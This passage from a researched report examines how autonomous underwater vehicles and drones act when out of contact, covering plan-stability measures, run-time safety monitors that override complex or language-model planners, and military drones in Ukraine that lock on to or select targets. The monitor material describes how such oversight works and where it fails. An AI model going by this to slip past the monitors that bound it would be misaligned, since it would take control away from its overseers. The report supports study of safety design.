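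The comments explain some of the differences between professions. One technologist, who mostly did standard mapping, saw no significant benefit for at least 75 percent of dives, because they follow regular patterns anyway. An engineer thought a planner covering every combination of place and goal might be impractical or bring little benefit. A geologist wrote that operators hesitate to give an expensive vehicle full freedom when they can't continuously track it. Another expert pointed out that ship time costs too much for scientists to risk losing a map that a conventional survey would produce.

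The researchers also spoke to three scientists outside the group of 25 who had used or planned to use adaptive software. In one project, an AUV could follow squid with an echo sounder, but the team fully used adaptive planning on only one dive in 50 missions. The scientist blamed funding agencies, which want the vehicle to collect as much data as possible and are slow to pay for autonomy. Another said the sponsors were happy with a regular grid. The AUV's time in the water was also a small part of a trip that included preparation, travel, launch and recovery, so a more efficient route would have saved little time.

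The differences between professions are less certain than the overall result. Each group had only four or five people, and one expert belonged to two of them. This expert reportedly put 100 percent on "failure to understand the technology", which alone adds 20 points to the researchers' average, yet the survey also quotes the same person calling the algorithms "reasonably well understood". The paper reports statistically significant differences, but its test treats points of confidence as separate observations. No lawyers took part, which may be why legal uncertainty came out at less than 6 percent. The survey also recorded only what experts believed was holding the technology back, and those beliefs may be wrong.

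No later survey appears to have repeated the questions, so any evidence that attitudes have changed comes from what operators do. Perseverance's operators have let the Mars rover rearrange its daily schedule since October 2023, after a long series of tests and gradual trials. Under water, the change is less obvious. During a trial of new planning software on the AUV Sentry in March 2025, the operators replaced its survey lines with those from an earlier dive. In 2026, specialists at NATO's maritime research centre wrote that they would still leave validated missions to conventional software. Operators seem to accept adaptation once they have watched it work for a long time, which fits the survey's emphasis on trials. But these are only a few cases, and the rover's operators were not part of the AUV community.

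### Changing the plan as little as possible

A planner can make its revisions easier to follow by keeping as much of the old plan as it can. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared repairing a plan that no longer fits with making a new one from scratch. They found that their repair method kept more of the old plan and was more efficient. They called the similarity between the old and new plans "stability", a term that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains was borrowed by analogy from control theory.

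The measure counts the actions that somebody who knows the old plan would get wrong. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the distance between them is

$$D(\pi,\pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|$$

The first term is the number of actions removed, and the second is the number added. A smaller distance means a more stable plan. If the old plan contained an action three times and the new one contains it once, that counts as two removals.

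The survey AUV's battery problem shows how the measure works. After six tracks, it had 14 left but enough energy for only nine. Suppose the software considers three revisions and, in this invented example, scores the resulting maps at 100, 92 and 80 points. To penalise change, it subtracts *w* points for every action added or removed:

$$\text{Score} = V - w\,D$$

| Revised plan | Removed | Added | *D* | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 1 | AUV leaves the old plan after |
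|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine new tracks, evenly spread | 14 | 9 | 23 | 100 | 77 | No time at all |
| Skip five scattered tracks, the first being track 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 92 | 87 | 22 minutes |
| Stop after track 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 80 | 75 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Without a penalty for changing the plan, the AUV spreads nine new tracks over the area. With a penalty of one point per change, it keeps nine of the old tracks and skips the other five. The choice switches when the penalty per change, *w*, reaches 8/18, or about 0.44. Whoever sets *w* therefore decides how much map quality to give up so that people on the ship can still use their copy of the plan.

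The original plan has a distance of zero, so a heavy enough penalty for surprising changes would make it score better than any other plan. But the AUV would then run out of power on the way home and be lost. To prevent this, the software has to rule out plans that break the battery limit before it compares scores.

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, built this kind of penalty into a planning problem. Repeating an action from the old plan carries no penalty, while each new or abandoned action adds a penalty of 1. The plan with the lowest total penalty is then the closest to the old one, and any ordinary planner that minimises cost can find it. They tested this on problems from a 2018 planning competition, altering the starting situation by carrying out one, two or five random actions.

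Delfi1, the planner that had won the competition, produced plans that differed from the old plan by 4 to 36 actions on average when it started from scratch, depending on the type of problem, and by 0 to 12 when it used repair. Repair did not always make a solution easier to find. Within half an hour, Delfi1 solved 243 of 318 problems from scratch but only 229 with repair, whereas a simpler search solved 118 from scratch and 189 with repair. Repair also usually stayed closer to the old plan with two planners that accept any workable solution instead of looking for the best. The exception was one type of problem with very long plans, where one of these planners changed about 1,160 actions on average when it tried to repair the old plan and about 605 when it started from scratch.

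None of these tests involved people trying to predict anything. Saetti and Scala give a good reason to expect stability to help, since people who have already checked a plan have less to recheck if most of it stays the same. But the number of changed actions is only a rough measure of surprise. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, object that it ignores order. If a plan changes from A then B to B then A, the count is zero, yet a ship waiting for the AUV at A would be in the wrong place.

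Their alternative finds the longest series of actions that both plans share in the same order, and counts every other action as missing or extra. The plans A–B and B–A contain four actions in total, of which one is missing and one is extra, so the difference is 0.5. They combine this figure with a comparison of the plans' expected end states, because a small change in the actions can lead to a very different outcome. Patrón worked in an underwater robotics laboratory, where this problem arises in practice.

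Neither measure accounts for timing, though. In the survey example, skipping scattered tracks and stopping after track 15 both remove five tracks and keep nine in their old order, so they are equally close to the original plan by both measures. But the ship crew's copy of the plan stays correct for more than three hours if the AUV stops after track 15, and for only 22 minutes if it skips track 8.

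### Corridors and frozen actions

One way to keep a vehicle predictable in the near term is to freeze the next hour of its plan. The software can change that hour only if there is a danger, but it can change anything later. Perseverance's commit window is a shorter freeze, though its purpose is to give the scheduler time to finish, not to warn anybody. With a one-hour freeze, the survey AUV would run tracks 7, 8 and 9 as planned, then spread its other six tracks across the remaining 11 planned ones.

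The freeze should last at least as long as it takes for news of a change to arrive and people to respond. If the AUV can send a message at the end of each 22-minute track, and the ship needs half an hour to haul in its equipment and move, an hour is about right, provided the message gets through. On a weak link, the AUV could stay on the old plan until the ship acknowledges the new one. In this example, it could do so until the end of track 15 without using its battery reserve, although each track it runs at the old spacing leaves fewer tracks for the rest of the area.

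A corridor limits where the vehicle can go instead of when. It is a strip that people set around each planned route, and the vehicle can move within it without telling anyone. If the strip is 100 metres wide, the AUV may shift up to 50 metres to either side of the route to avoid a rock or get a better sonar angle. Corridors can also have opening times. If the AUV has to stay in the western half of the survey area until 14:00, another crew can lower instruments into the eastern half at noon without knowing which track the AUV is on.

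The corridor rules out some good options. An AUV that may move only 50 metres sideways can't go round a 300-metre-long fishing net. It has to climb over the net, skip the track or ask for permission. A wider corridor would solve this but leave less water for everyone else, including any other AUV in the area.

Freezes and corridors work only if the planner follows them. A conventional planner can treat them as constraints and exclude any plan that breaks them, but a programming error or a faulty position estimate could still take the vehicle outside its corridor. If the planner is a language model, designers have even less reason to expect it to follow a written instruction every time.

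### A simple monitor over a complex planner

Designers can instead put a small, separate program between the planner and the motors. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual arrangement. The planner's commands pass through unchanged while the vehicle is safely within its limits. Near the edge, a backup controller takes over:

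$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{backup}} & \text{if } h(x) \le \varepsilon \\ u_{\text{planner}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors and *x* is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The function *h* measures how much room the backup still has to keep the vehicle safe, and is zero when there is none left. The small margin ε makes the switch happen before *h* reaches zero.

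The monitor cannot simply wait until the vehicle reaches the boundary. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no braking will save it. For a vehicle heading straight for a boundary *d* metres away at speed *v*, with a maximum braking rate *a*,

$$h = 2ad - v^2$$

This is zero when the distance left exactly equals the braking distance, $v^2/2a$. In practice, the monitor also has to allow for the time *τ* it takes to react and for an error *e* in the estimated position. It should therefore take over when

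$$d \le \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + e$$

Suppose the survey AUV is heading for the edge of a shipping lane at 1.5 metres per second. It can slow down by 0.1 metres per second every second, the monitor needs 2 seconds to react, and its estimated position could be wrong by 20 metres. The braking distance is 11 metres and the reaction time adds 3, so the monitor has to intervene 34 metres from the edge. Most of that distance comes from the position error. If the AUV has gone so long without a satellite fix that the error could be 200 metres, the distance rises to 214 metres.

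For the AUV to map all of a 2 km square, the boundary has to lie at least that far outside it, which increases the area others must stay out of from 4.3 to 5.9 square kilometres. Better navigation would give the AUV the same freedom while keeping others out of a smaller area.

The vehicle also has to stop somewhere it can remain. If a current of half a metre per second is flowing towards the lane, an AUV that only stops moving through the water will drift 20 metres in 40 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues require the backup manoeuvre to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. A helicopter can land, or hover for as long as its energy lasts, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The AUV would have to turn back and hold its position against the current, or surface if the water above is clear.

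Engineers can work out the safe states beforehand or let the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre during the mission. The first method leaves little to compute on board but becomes very difficult for complicated vehicles. The second handles changing conditions better, but small errors in the simulation add up if the manoeuvre takes a long time.

Switching abruptly from the planner to the backup can itself cause problems. If the planner keeps steering for the boundary, control may pass back and forth between the two programs. Designers can make the backup keep control until the vehicle is well inside the limits. They can also use a filter that picks the safe command closest to the planner's. At the edge of its area, an AUV with such a filter might turn just enough to run alongside the boundary instead of braking at full power.

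The monitor appeals to testers mainly because they don't have to foresee the planner's decisions. It checks only where the vehicle is and where it is heading, so it works the same way whether the planner is a language model or a simple list of waypoints. Engineers can also improve the planner later without proving again that the whole vehicle is safe.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to bound a complex function in this way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a draft of its second edition in *ASTM F3269*. Under this draft, developers must build the monitor and the backup to the reliability that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the complex function may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, developers must add it or forbid operation in that condition.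 The limits can cover a flight's area, altitude, speed and duration.

Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which is harder than it looks. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) tries to avoid this requirement for cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control) by relying on checks while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guarantee holds only as far as the model of the vehicle is accurate. For example, an AUV with a net around its propeller can't brake or turn as well as the monitor assumes.

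### How monitors have performed

The best-known monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, overrides human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing to identify why the aircraft was diving.

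The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the company counted later. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the system continues.

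These rescues show that a monitor can take control correctly at the last moment in real flight, but not how often it took over needlessly. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for its fighters, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A monitor that interfered more often would be safer in theory but less predictable for the pilot, who might want to switch it off.

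NASA tested a monitor called Safeguard on small drones. It carries its own satellite receiver, runs separately from the autopilot and can cut power to the motors if the drone is about to leave its permitted area. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, describe 48 flights with a total of 4 hours in the air. The drones worked in a square with 50-metre sides, whose edge was about 27 metres from the boundary at the closest point. The team introduced the system in stages:

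1. A light on the drone came on whenever Safeguard would have ended the flight.
2. Safeguard triggered a wire cutter, but the wire was not connected to anything.
3. The team put the cutter on the motors' power wire and flew two drones towards the boundary on purpose. Safeguard cut the power and both fell.

The 27 metres have to cover the fall as well as the decision. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at 30 metres would take 2.5 seconds to reach the ground, and at 5 metres per second it would travel 12 metres horizontally in that time. Wind can carry it further, so the team used the two crashes to improve its predictions of where a drone would land.

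Safeguard never signalled an end to a flight that stayed within the square, at up to 5 metres per second and 30 metres altitude. But if it wrongly cut the power once in every 100 hours, there would have been only about a 4 percent chance of seeing this in four hours of tests. Moving the satellite antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone greatly reduced the position errors.

Cutting the power gives people nearby a very firm guarantee but sacrifices the vehicle. A monitor can often intervene less drastically. Ancel (2024) describes later NASA flights in which small drones encountered several hazards along the route, sometimes simultaneously. The system assessed the risk and dealt with each hazard, and the drone then continued. A pilot could also step in, which would not be possible if the link were lost.

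Tests with AI planners are at an earlier stage. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System* describes a "watchdog" from Johns Hopkins University that checks the commands a drone's AI computer sends to its autopilot. The US Air Force tried it for three days on a drone small enough to launch by hand. The F-16 record is therefore much stronger evidence for the monitor itself than for a monitor paired with an AI planner. Such a planner might approach the limits far more often than a trained pilot does.

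### When predictability and adaptability conflict

Adapting can make a vehicle easier to predict. If the survey AUV sticks to its 20 tracks in an unexpected current, the crew know its route for several hours, but then it runs out of power somewhere on the way home. If it is allowed to drop tracks, they know less about its route but can be much more confident that it will return.

Earlier simulations also support this. When resources were tight, Harris and colleagues' AUV completed more of its missions if it could change its goals, and Mondal and colleagues' drone kept much closer to its planned flight times if it could replan. The vehicles' actions along the way became somewhat less predictable, but people could be more certain about whether or when they would arrive.

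A vehicle can follow a fixed plan predictably and still do the wrong thing. The simulated aircraft that landed against the traffic after the wind changed was following its flight plan, as controllers expected. Predictability is most useful when somebody can act on the prediction. If nobody else is within 50 km of an AUV, its crew have little reason to make it keep to an outdated route.

The wrong people may also be able to predict where a vehicle will go. Someone who sees a drone take the same route every morning can wait for it or block its way. To prevent this, operators could have the vehicle's software generate the order of its destinations from a secret number. Anyone with the number could reproduce the order and know where the vehicle should be, but an observer would see no pattern. Once the vehicle adapts to something it has sensed, however, the operators' copy of the order is also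 wrong, and they can rely only on the preset limits to predict its movements.

Those limits are probably the best compromise in most cases, because they leave the vehicle free to adapt while giving other people the information they most need. An adversary who learns only the boundaries of a large area gains little. Those boundaries are not much more useful to operators trying to find the vehicle, so the operators may also need a fixed meeting place or a latest time of return.

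Limits, like plans, can go out of date. If a fishing fleet moves into the survey area while the AUV is out of contact, the boundary that protected other people now keeps the AUV among their nets. Limits can also conflict. One monitor may block the AUV from entering the shipping lane while another steers it away from a net, when the only way around the net is through the lane. The draft aviation standard requires designers to set clear priorities for such conflicts but lets them choose the priorities. For the AUV, they might rank staying out of the lane above avoiding the net, and have it stop and back away if it can't do both.

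A monitor also enforces only what it can measure. One expert in the AUV survey thought that hard safety rules could already make adaptive planning safe for the vehicle, and that the remaining difficulty was delivering the result users expected. An AUV dragging a net across a reef might stay within all its limits, in which case the monitor would not intervene.

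## Military vehicles out of contact

Unlike the survey AUV, a military vehicle has an opponent who can jam its link, listen for its transmissions and learn how it usually behaves. Armed forces therefore have stronger reasons than scientists to let a vehicle continue without contact, and some of the decisions it then faces are matters of life and death.

"Autonomous" can refer to four separate functions: navigation, replanning, target selection and the attack itself. Navigation means working out where the vehicle is and following a route, while target selection determines which object or person it will attack. A drone can navigate by itself for hours and leave all decisions about force to a pilot, or a pilot can steer it most of the way and let software steer the rest. News reports often call both "AI drones".

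### What an opponent changes

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links and satellite positioning. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It describes small jammers that protect a single valuable vehicle by cutting a drone's radio link during its final approach, and large ones that cover a wide area. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones.

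An opponent can also use jamming to exploit a fixed fallback. If a drone returns home whenever its link fails, an opponent can jam the link to send it away and, if it flies straight back, watch its path to learn where it came from. The fallback that best protects people around a civilian airport may therefore be a poor choice near a front line.

Transmitting is risky because an opponent may detect the signal. In the earlier example, surfacing to ask for advice used time worth 20 points to the AUV, and an answer was worth 50. Suppose surfacing also carries a 1 percent chance that an enemy finds the vehicle, and losing it would subtract 1,000 points. The expected loss from surfacing rises to 30 points, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 60 percent, up from 40. If the risk of detection is 3 percent, asking isn't worthwhile even when an answer is certain.

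Air traffic controllers wanted everyone to know where a lost-link aircraft would go, but in war only its own side should know. Ukraine's Delta software gives its forces a shared picture of where each drone is and whose it is, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A drone that keeps radio silence can't update that picture, so if it changes its route, its own side may be as surprised as the enemy.

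Armed forces want autonomy to save personnel as well as to overcome jamming. CSIS estimates in the same analysis that attacking one target with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Software that took over some of their work would let the same number of people operate more drones, which matters to Ukraine because Russia has more soldiers.

### Undersea vehicles

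Underwater vehicles can be out of contact even without jamming. García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom collected public information on 60 uncrewed surface and underwater vehicles that 17 countries were developing for military use in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a 2025 study published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They explain that designers generally give underwater vehicles more autonomy, unless a cable connects them to an operator, because communication and navigation are difficult under water.

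Some of the 60 vehicles can travel more than 1,000 km, which would take nearly eight days at the survey AUV's speed. Some can wait for weeks or months in a low-energy mode. During that time, the software has to track the vehicle's position, manage its battery and respond to faults. None of this involves choosing targets, so a vehicle that maps the seabed or looks for mines can make all of these decisions and leave the use of force to people.

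For 53 percent of the underwater vehicles, García García and colleagues could not determine whether they carry weapons or could carry them. Public sources described 62 percent of the surface vehicles as armed. The United States has bought Boeing's Orca, a large underwater vehicle whose advertised tasks include detecting and laying mines, hunting submarines and carrying out strikes. The researchers found no further details, so the public does not know which of these tasks Orca could carry out without first contacting an operator.

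Mine laying is a special case because the vehicle does not select the target. People can choose in advance where it leaves a mine, and a sensor in the mine then determines which ship sets it off. Better planning software on the vehicle does not improve that selection.

Researchers verified 43 attacks by armed uncrewed vessels between 2019 and 2024. There was one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024, mostly in the Black Sea and the Red Sea. The count is incomplete because information about attacks was often fragmentary. Surface vessels carried out nearly all of the attacks. Since surface vessels can use radio and satellites, these attacks provide little evidence of how an armed vehicle behaves when nobody can reach it. That may change, because most of the recent programmes in the study are for underwater vehicles.

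A vehicle that fails while out of contact may also be found by strangers. Unidentified uncrewed vessels have washed ashore in Indonesia, Romania, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, and the researchers could not establish who sent them or why.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine usually steer by live video. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres in that time, so the move-and-wait strategy does not work here.

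Many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) relays an account of it that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave to Business Insider. The pilot finds and marks an object. Software on the drone then tracks it and corrects the flight path until impact, even if the video and commands stop. Zhluktenko emphasised that these drones are not fully autonomous weapons, because the operator makes the final choice of target.

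This leaves the decision to attack with a person, but the person has to make it earlier. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second locks on from 500 metres, it takes 25 seconds to arrive. CSIS gives recognition distances of up to 2 km in the best conditions, which the drone would take 100 seconds to cover. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target during that time and the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack. Locking on from farther away helps against jamming, but it makes the pilot's information older when the drone strikes.

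Target lock doesn't help if jamming starts before the pilot has found a target. One widely used system lets the pilot fix the drone's height, speed and direction so it keeps flying through the jammed area, and the pilot resumes control on the other side. The software does not replan or choose anything during that time.

In long-range drones, by contrast, software tends to handle most of the navigation, and a person may take over at the end. CSIS describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lyutyi, that flew parts of its route by itself, while its operator steered most of the final approach by hand. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Geran drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain. This makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam, but does not by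 itself let them choose what to hit.

In Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation in June 2025, drones that lost contact near Russian airbases followed their programmed routes and struck the targets that people had assigned to them, according to 24 Канал.

### How much onboard guidance helps

The most widely quoted figures, from the CSIS interviews, are drone strike success rates of about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. CSIS summarises this as a three- to fourfold increase, which is correct only if the starting rate is 20 percent. If it is 10 percent, the increase is seven- to eightfold.

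The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If guidance raises everyone to 70 or 80 percent, a highly skilled pilot's success rate increases by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing a skill that takes long training, rather than from resisting jamming.

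These figures are estimates from soldiers, officials and companies, some of which sell the guidance systems. CSIS does not describe a trial comparing similar pilots attacking similar targets with and without the software. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. A large improvement is plausible because target lock guides the drone when the link most often fails, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

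Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, ran a more formal test in 2026. InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) calls it the first large test of the technology with a single scenario and set criteria. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts. On each attempt, the drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it without help from the pilot. Two hits counted as a pass, and six manufacturers passed.

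If each attempt has the same chance *p* of a hit, the chance of at least two hits in three attempts is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The next table shows how often at least six of seven manufacturers would pass if all their drones were equally good.

| Chance of a hit per attempt | One manufacturer passes | At least six of seven pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
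| 80% | 90% | 84% |

The result is consistent with the 70 to 80 percent hit rate in the CSIS interviews, but also with a rate of only 60 percent. The ministry did not report a comparison with unguided drones. The published conditions do not mention jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles, so the test is weak evidence of how the drones would perform in a real battle.

The ministry adds that hits using AI guidance have grown tenfold since the beginning of the year. This shows that Ukraine is using the technology much more, but without the number of guided drones that missed, it's unclear whether the technology has become more accurate.

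### When software chooses the target

Target lock follows an object that a person has marked. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian experts and officials believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then selected the final target itself. The software could recognise objects such as propane tanks.

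The evidence for this is fairly strong but indirect. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small commercial computers in the wreckage, and the computer from this attack was not encrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, as well as code that, according to the experts, showed which objects the software could recognise and attack. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but its article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people.

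The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached its target because it failed to get round a building near the station. The immediate failure was therefore in navigation or obstacle avoidance, and there is no sign that the software mistook a person for a propane tank. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station, where civilians were likely to be. With a live link, an operator could have tried to steer round the building or abandoned the attack, but the link itself would not have given them a reason to do either.

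InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports a single Ukrainian trial, as described by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center. Quadcopters flew to the front line, then switched to a mode in which they looked for and attacked any target within a set area. Drones with human pilots later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Nobody appears to have watched the attacks, and it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

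Ukrainian soldiers and officials, however, generally say that people still make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). This may well be true of nearly all Ukrainian drones in service, but Meduza notes that Ukraine's forces are also testing software in Crimea that selects targets independently.

Misidentification is harder to measure than a navigation error. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage keep changing, so developers have to retrain recognition software on new battlefield images. A drone that stays out of contact keeps the version it had at launch. Most of this software is small and specialised because the most capable general-purpose models are too large for most drones, and GovAI expects that to remain true for now.

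Even accurate targeting software can make many mistakes if it is used in the wrong area. As an invented example, suppose the software correctly recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road with 50 civilian trucks for every military one, it would on average select one civilian truck for every 0.95 military trucks, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. In an area with ten military trucks for every civilian one, only about 0.2 percent would be. The choice of area can therefore matter more than the quality of the software. If people fix the area before launch and families then begin to flee along that road, the share of civilian targets rises sharply, and nobody can tell a drone without a link that the traffic has changed.

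### The Swedish trial

In September 2026, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reported on a Swedish drone that chose its target using a map drawn by a human. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) relays the details. The test took place in January 2026 over a snowy range. ALMA, a small drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits of the mission and started it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, and the communication link worked throughout.

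The software came from Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University. SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, lists Scaleout as a 2025 participant in DIANA, a NATO programme for companies with new defence technology. Taking part in DIANA does not mean that NATO ran the trial or has adopted the drone.

Scaleout published its own account in February, seven months before the news reports. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test at Karlskoga in which one drone carried out the whole sequence with its onboard computer:

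1. It searched the area and classified the objects it recognised.
2. It estimated where each one was.
3. It ranked them using criteria that people had set for the mission.
4. If it lost sight of the chosen object, it flew to the last known position and looked again.
5. When it found the object, it steered towards it.

According to Scaleout, no operator took part in the pursuit, and the final position estimates were within 1 to 2 metres of the actual position. The company does not report how many times it ran the test or how often the drone ranked the wrong object first, and it does not mention any civilian objects on the range. The figures therefore support the claim that the drone could locate and follow an object, but not that it could choose the right object in a place where people live.

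The accounts do not match completely. Scaleout names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as targets instead of an engineering vehicle. They may describe separate flights at the same event. BAE Systems' press release about its three-day winter demonstration in Karlskoga doesn't mention a strike. Scaleout also first describes a drone with no network connection or GPS, but later lists GPS drift among the sources of error.

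The drone ignored a link that was still working, so its attack does not show that it could cope with losing the link. The standby pilot could have stopped the attack if the software had ranked the wrong object first, but would not be able to do so in a real mission under jamming.

The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can also choose a target without an operator. It finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch. But radar transmitters emit a distinctive signal, while the Swedish drone had to classify vehicles from camera images and rank them, which leaves more room for error.

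The table compares the systems by which decisions passed to software.

| System | Navigation | Replanning | Target selection | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-endurance undersea vehicles | Software | Software handles faults and energy | Often not public | Often not public |
| Small Ukrainian drone with target lock | Pilot, then software | Software corrects the final path | Pilot | Pilot decides, software completes |
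| Drone at Zaporizhzhia | Software, to a place people set | Failed to avoid a building | Software, near that place | Software, with no way to cancel |
| Aero Center's trial | Programmed flight to the front | Not reported | Software, in a set area | Software |
| Swedish trial | Software, within human limits | Software could change to a higher-ranked target | Software, using human criteria | Software, with a pilot on standby |

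### When a group loses contact

Several drones can share work that one could not finish alone, and if one drops out, the others can in principle take over its tasks. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine's efforts were still small experiments, and that nobody there had developed a full swarm, in which drones communicate, decide and adapt together. Janes describes Norway's Valkyrie software for autonomous drones as part of an ongoing research project. Scaleout also presents coordination between several drones as a next step.

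The six or so drones that flew together over Zaporizhzhia may not have been cooperating. They transmitted no radio signals, so they could not have divided up targets by radio during the flight. Each may have been following its own program.

Reassigning tasks is difficult because a silent vehicle may have failed or may only be out of contact. Suppose four reconnaissance drones have each taken three squares of a map, and one of them stops transmitting. If it has crashed, nobody is searching its squares, but if jamming has only cut it off, it is probably still working. Say that searching a square is worth 10 points and that taking over a square from another drone uses time worth 4 points. Taking over is then worthwhile if the chance that the silent drone has failed is above 40 percent. In an area with heavy jamming, working drones often go silent too, so the others should wait longer before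 taking over.

Jamming can also split the group. If it separates the four drones into two pairs, each pair may treat the other as lost and search all 12 squares. For reconnaissance, this only wastes time and battery charge. If the drones are armed, a split could be much more dangerous, because one pair might receive an order to cancel an attack while the other carries on. Designers can reduce this danger by letting drones freely pass each other search tasks but not permission to attack.

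Uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed fighter may still have a short-range link to its pilot if they lose contact with their base. The pilot can then decide which aircraft does what, though probably not while also fighting.

### Keeping a person connected

Armed forces can also respond to jamming by making the link harder to break. A relay passes signals around a hill or over the horizon. In a mesh network, each drone relays signals for the others, so a message can take another route if one drone is lost. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *Very difficult to defeat* that Russia uses such networks, along with cameras on long-range attack drones, in its strikes on Kyiv.

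Extra routes help most when they fail independently. If a message has to cross three radio links, each with a 90 percent chance of working, it gets through 73 percent of the time. A second, independent route of the same kind raises the chance to 93 percent. But a powerful jammer may cut both routes at once. CSIS reports that relays are not always available or reliable at the front.

Satellite internet removes the need for a chain of relays on the ground. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone, the Zozulia, that crews can operate from a control room anywhere in the country. But Zhluktenko told Business Insider that another drone, the Hornet, can lose its satellite signal in sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, and that it then uses target lock to finish the attack. A stronger link shortens the time software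 acts alone but may not eliminate it.

A drone can avoid radio altogether by unwinding a thin fibre-optic cable as it flies, which carries the video and the commands. Jamming has no effect on the cable, and the drone doesn't reveal itself by transmitting. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range. It can also snag or break, so the drone still needs a fallback. A cable suits a single drone on a short flight much better than a group of drones that keep changing places.

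All of these methods keep a person in control, but they do not ensure that the person protects civilians. Moroziuk describes Russian pilots using live video from small drones near the front to hunt soldiers, and also civilians on their way to work. A communications link can help a commander who wants to prevent civilian deaths, because it gives the operator a chance to notice a mistake and stop.

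A short order to cancel may get through when video does not, but the designers still have to decide what the drone does if it receives nothing. Jamming can block an order to cancel if the drone continues by default, but making it stop by default would let a jammer prevent every attack, which the designers were trying to avoid.

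## Who authorises force when nobody can be reached

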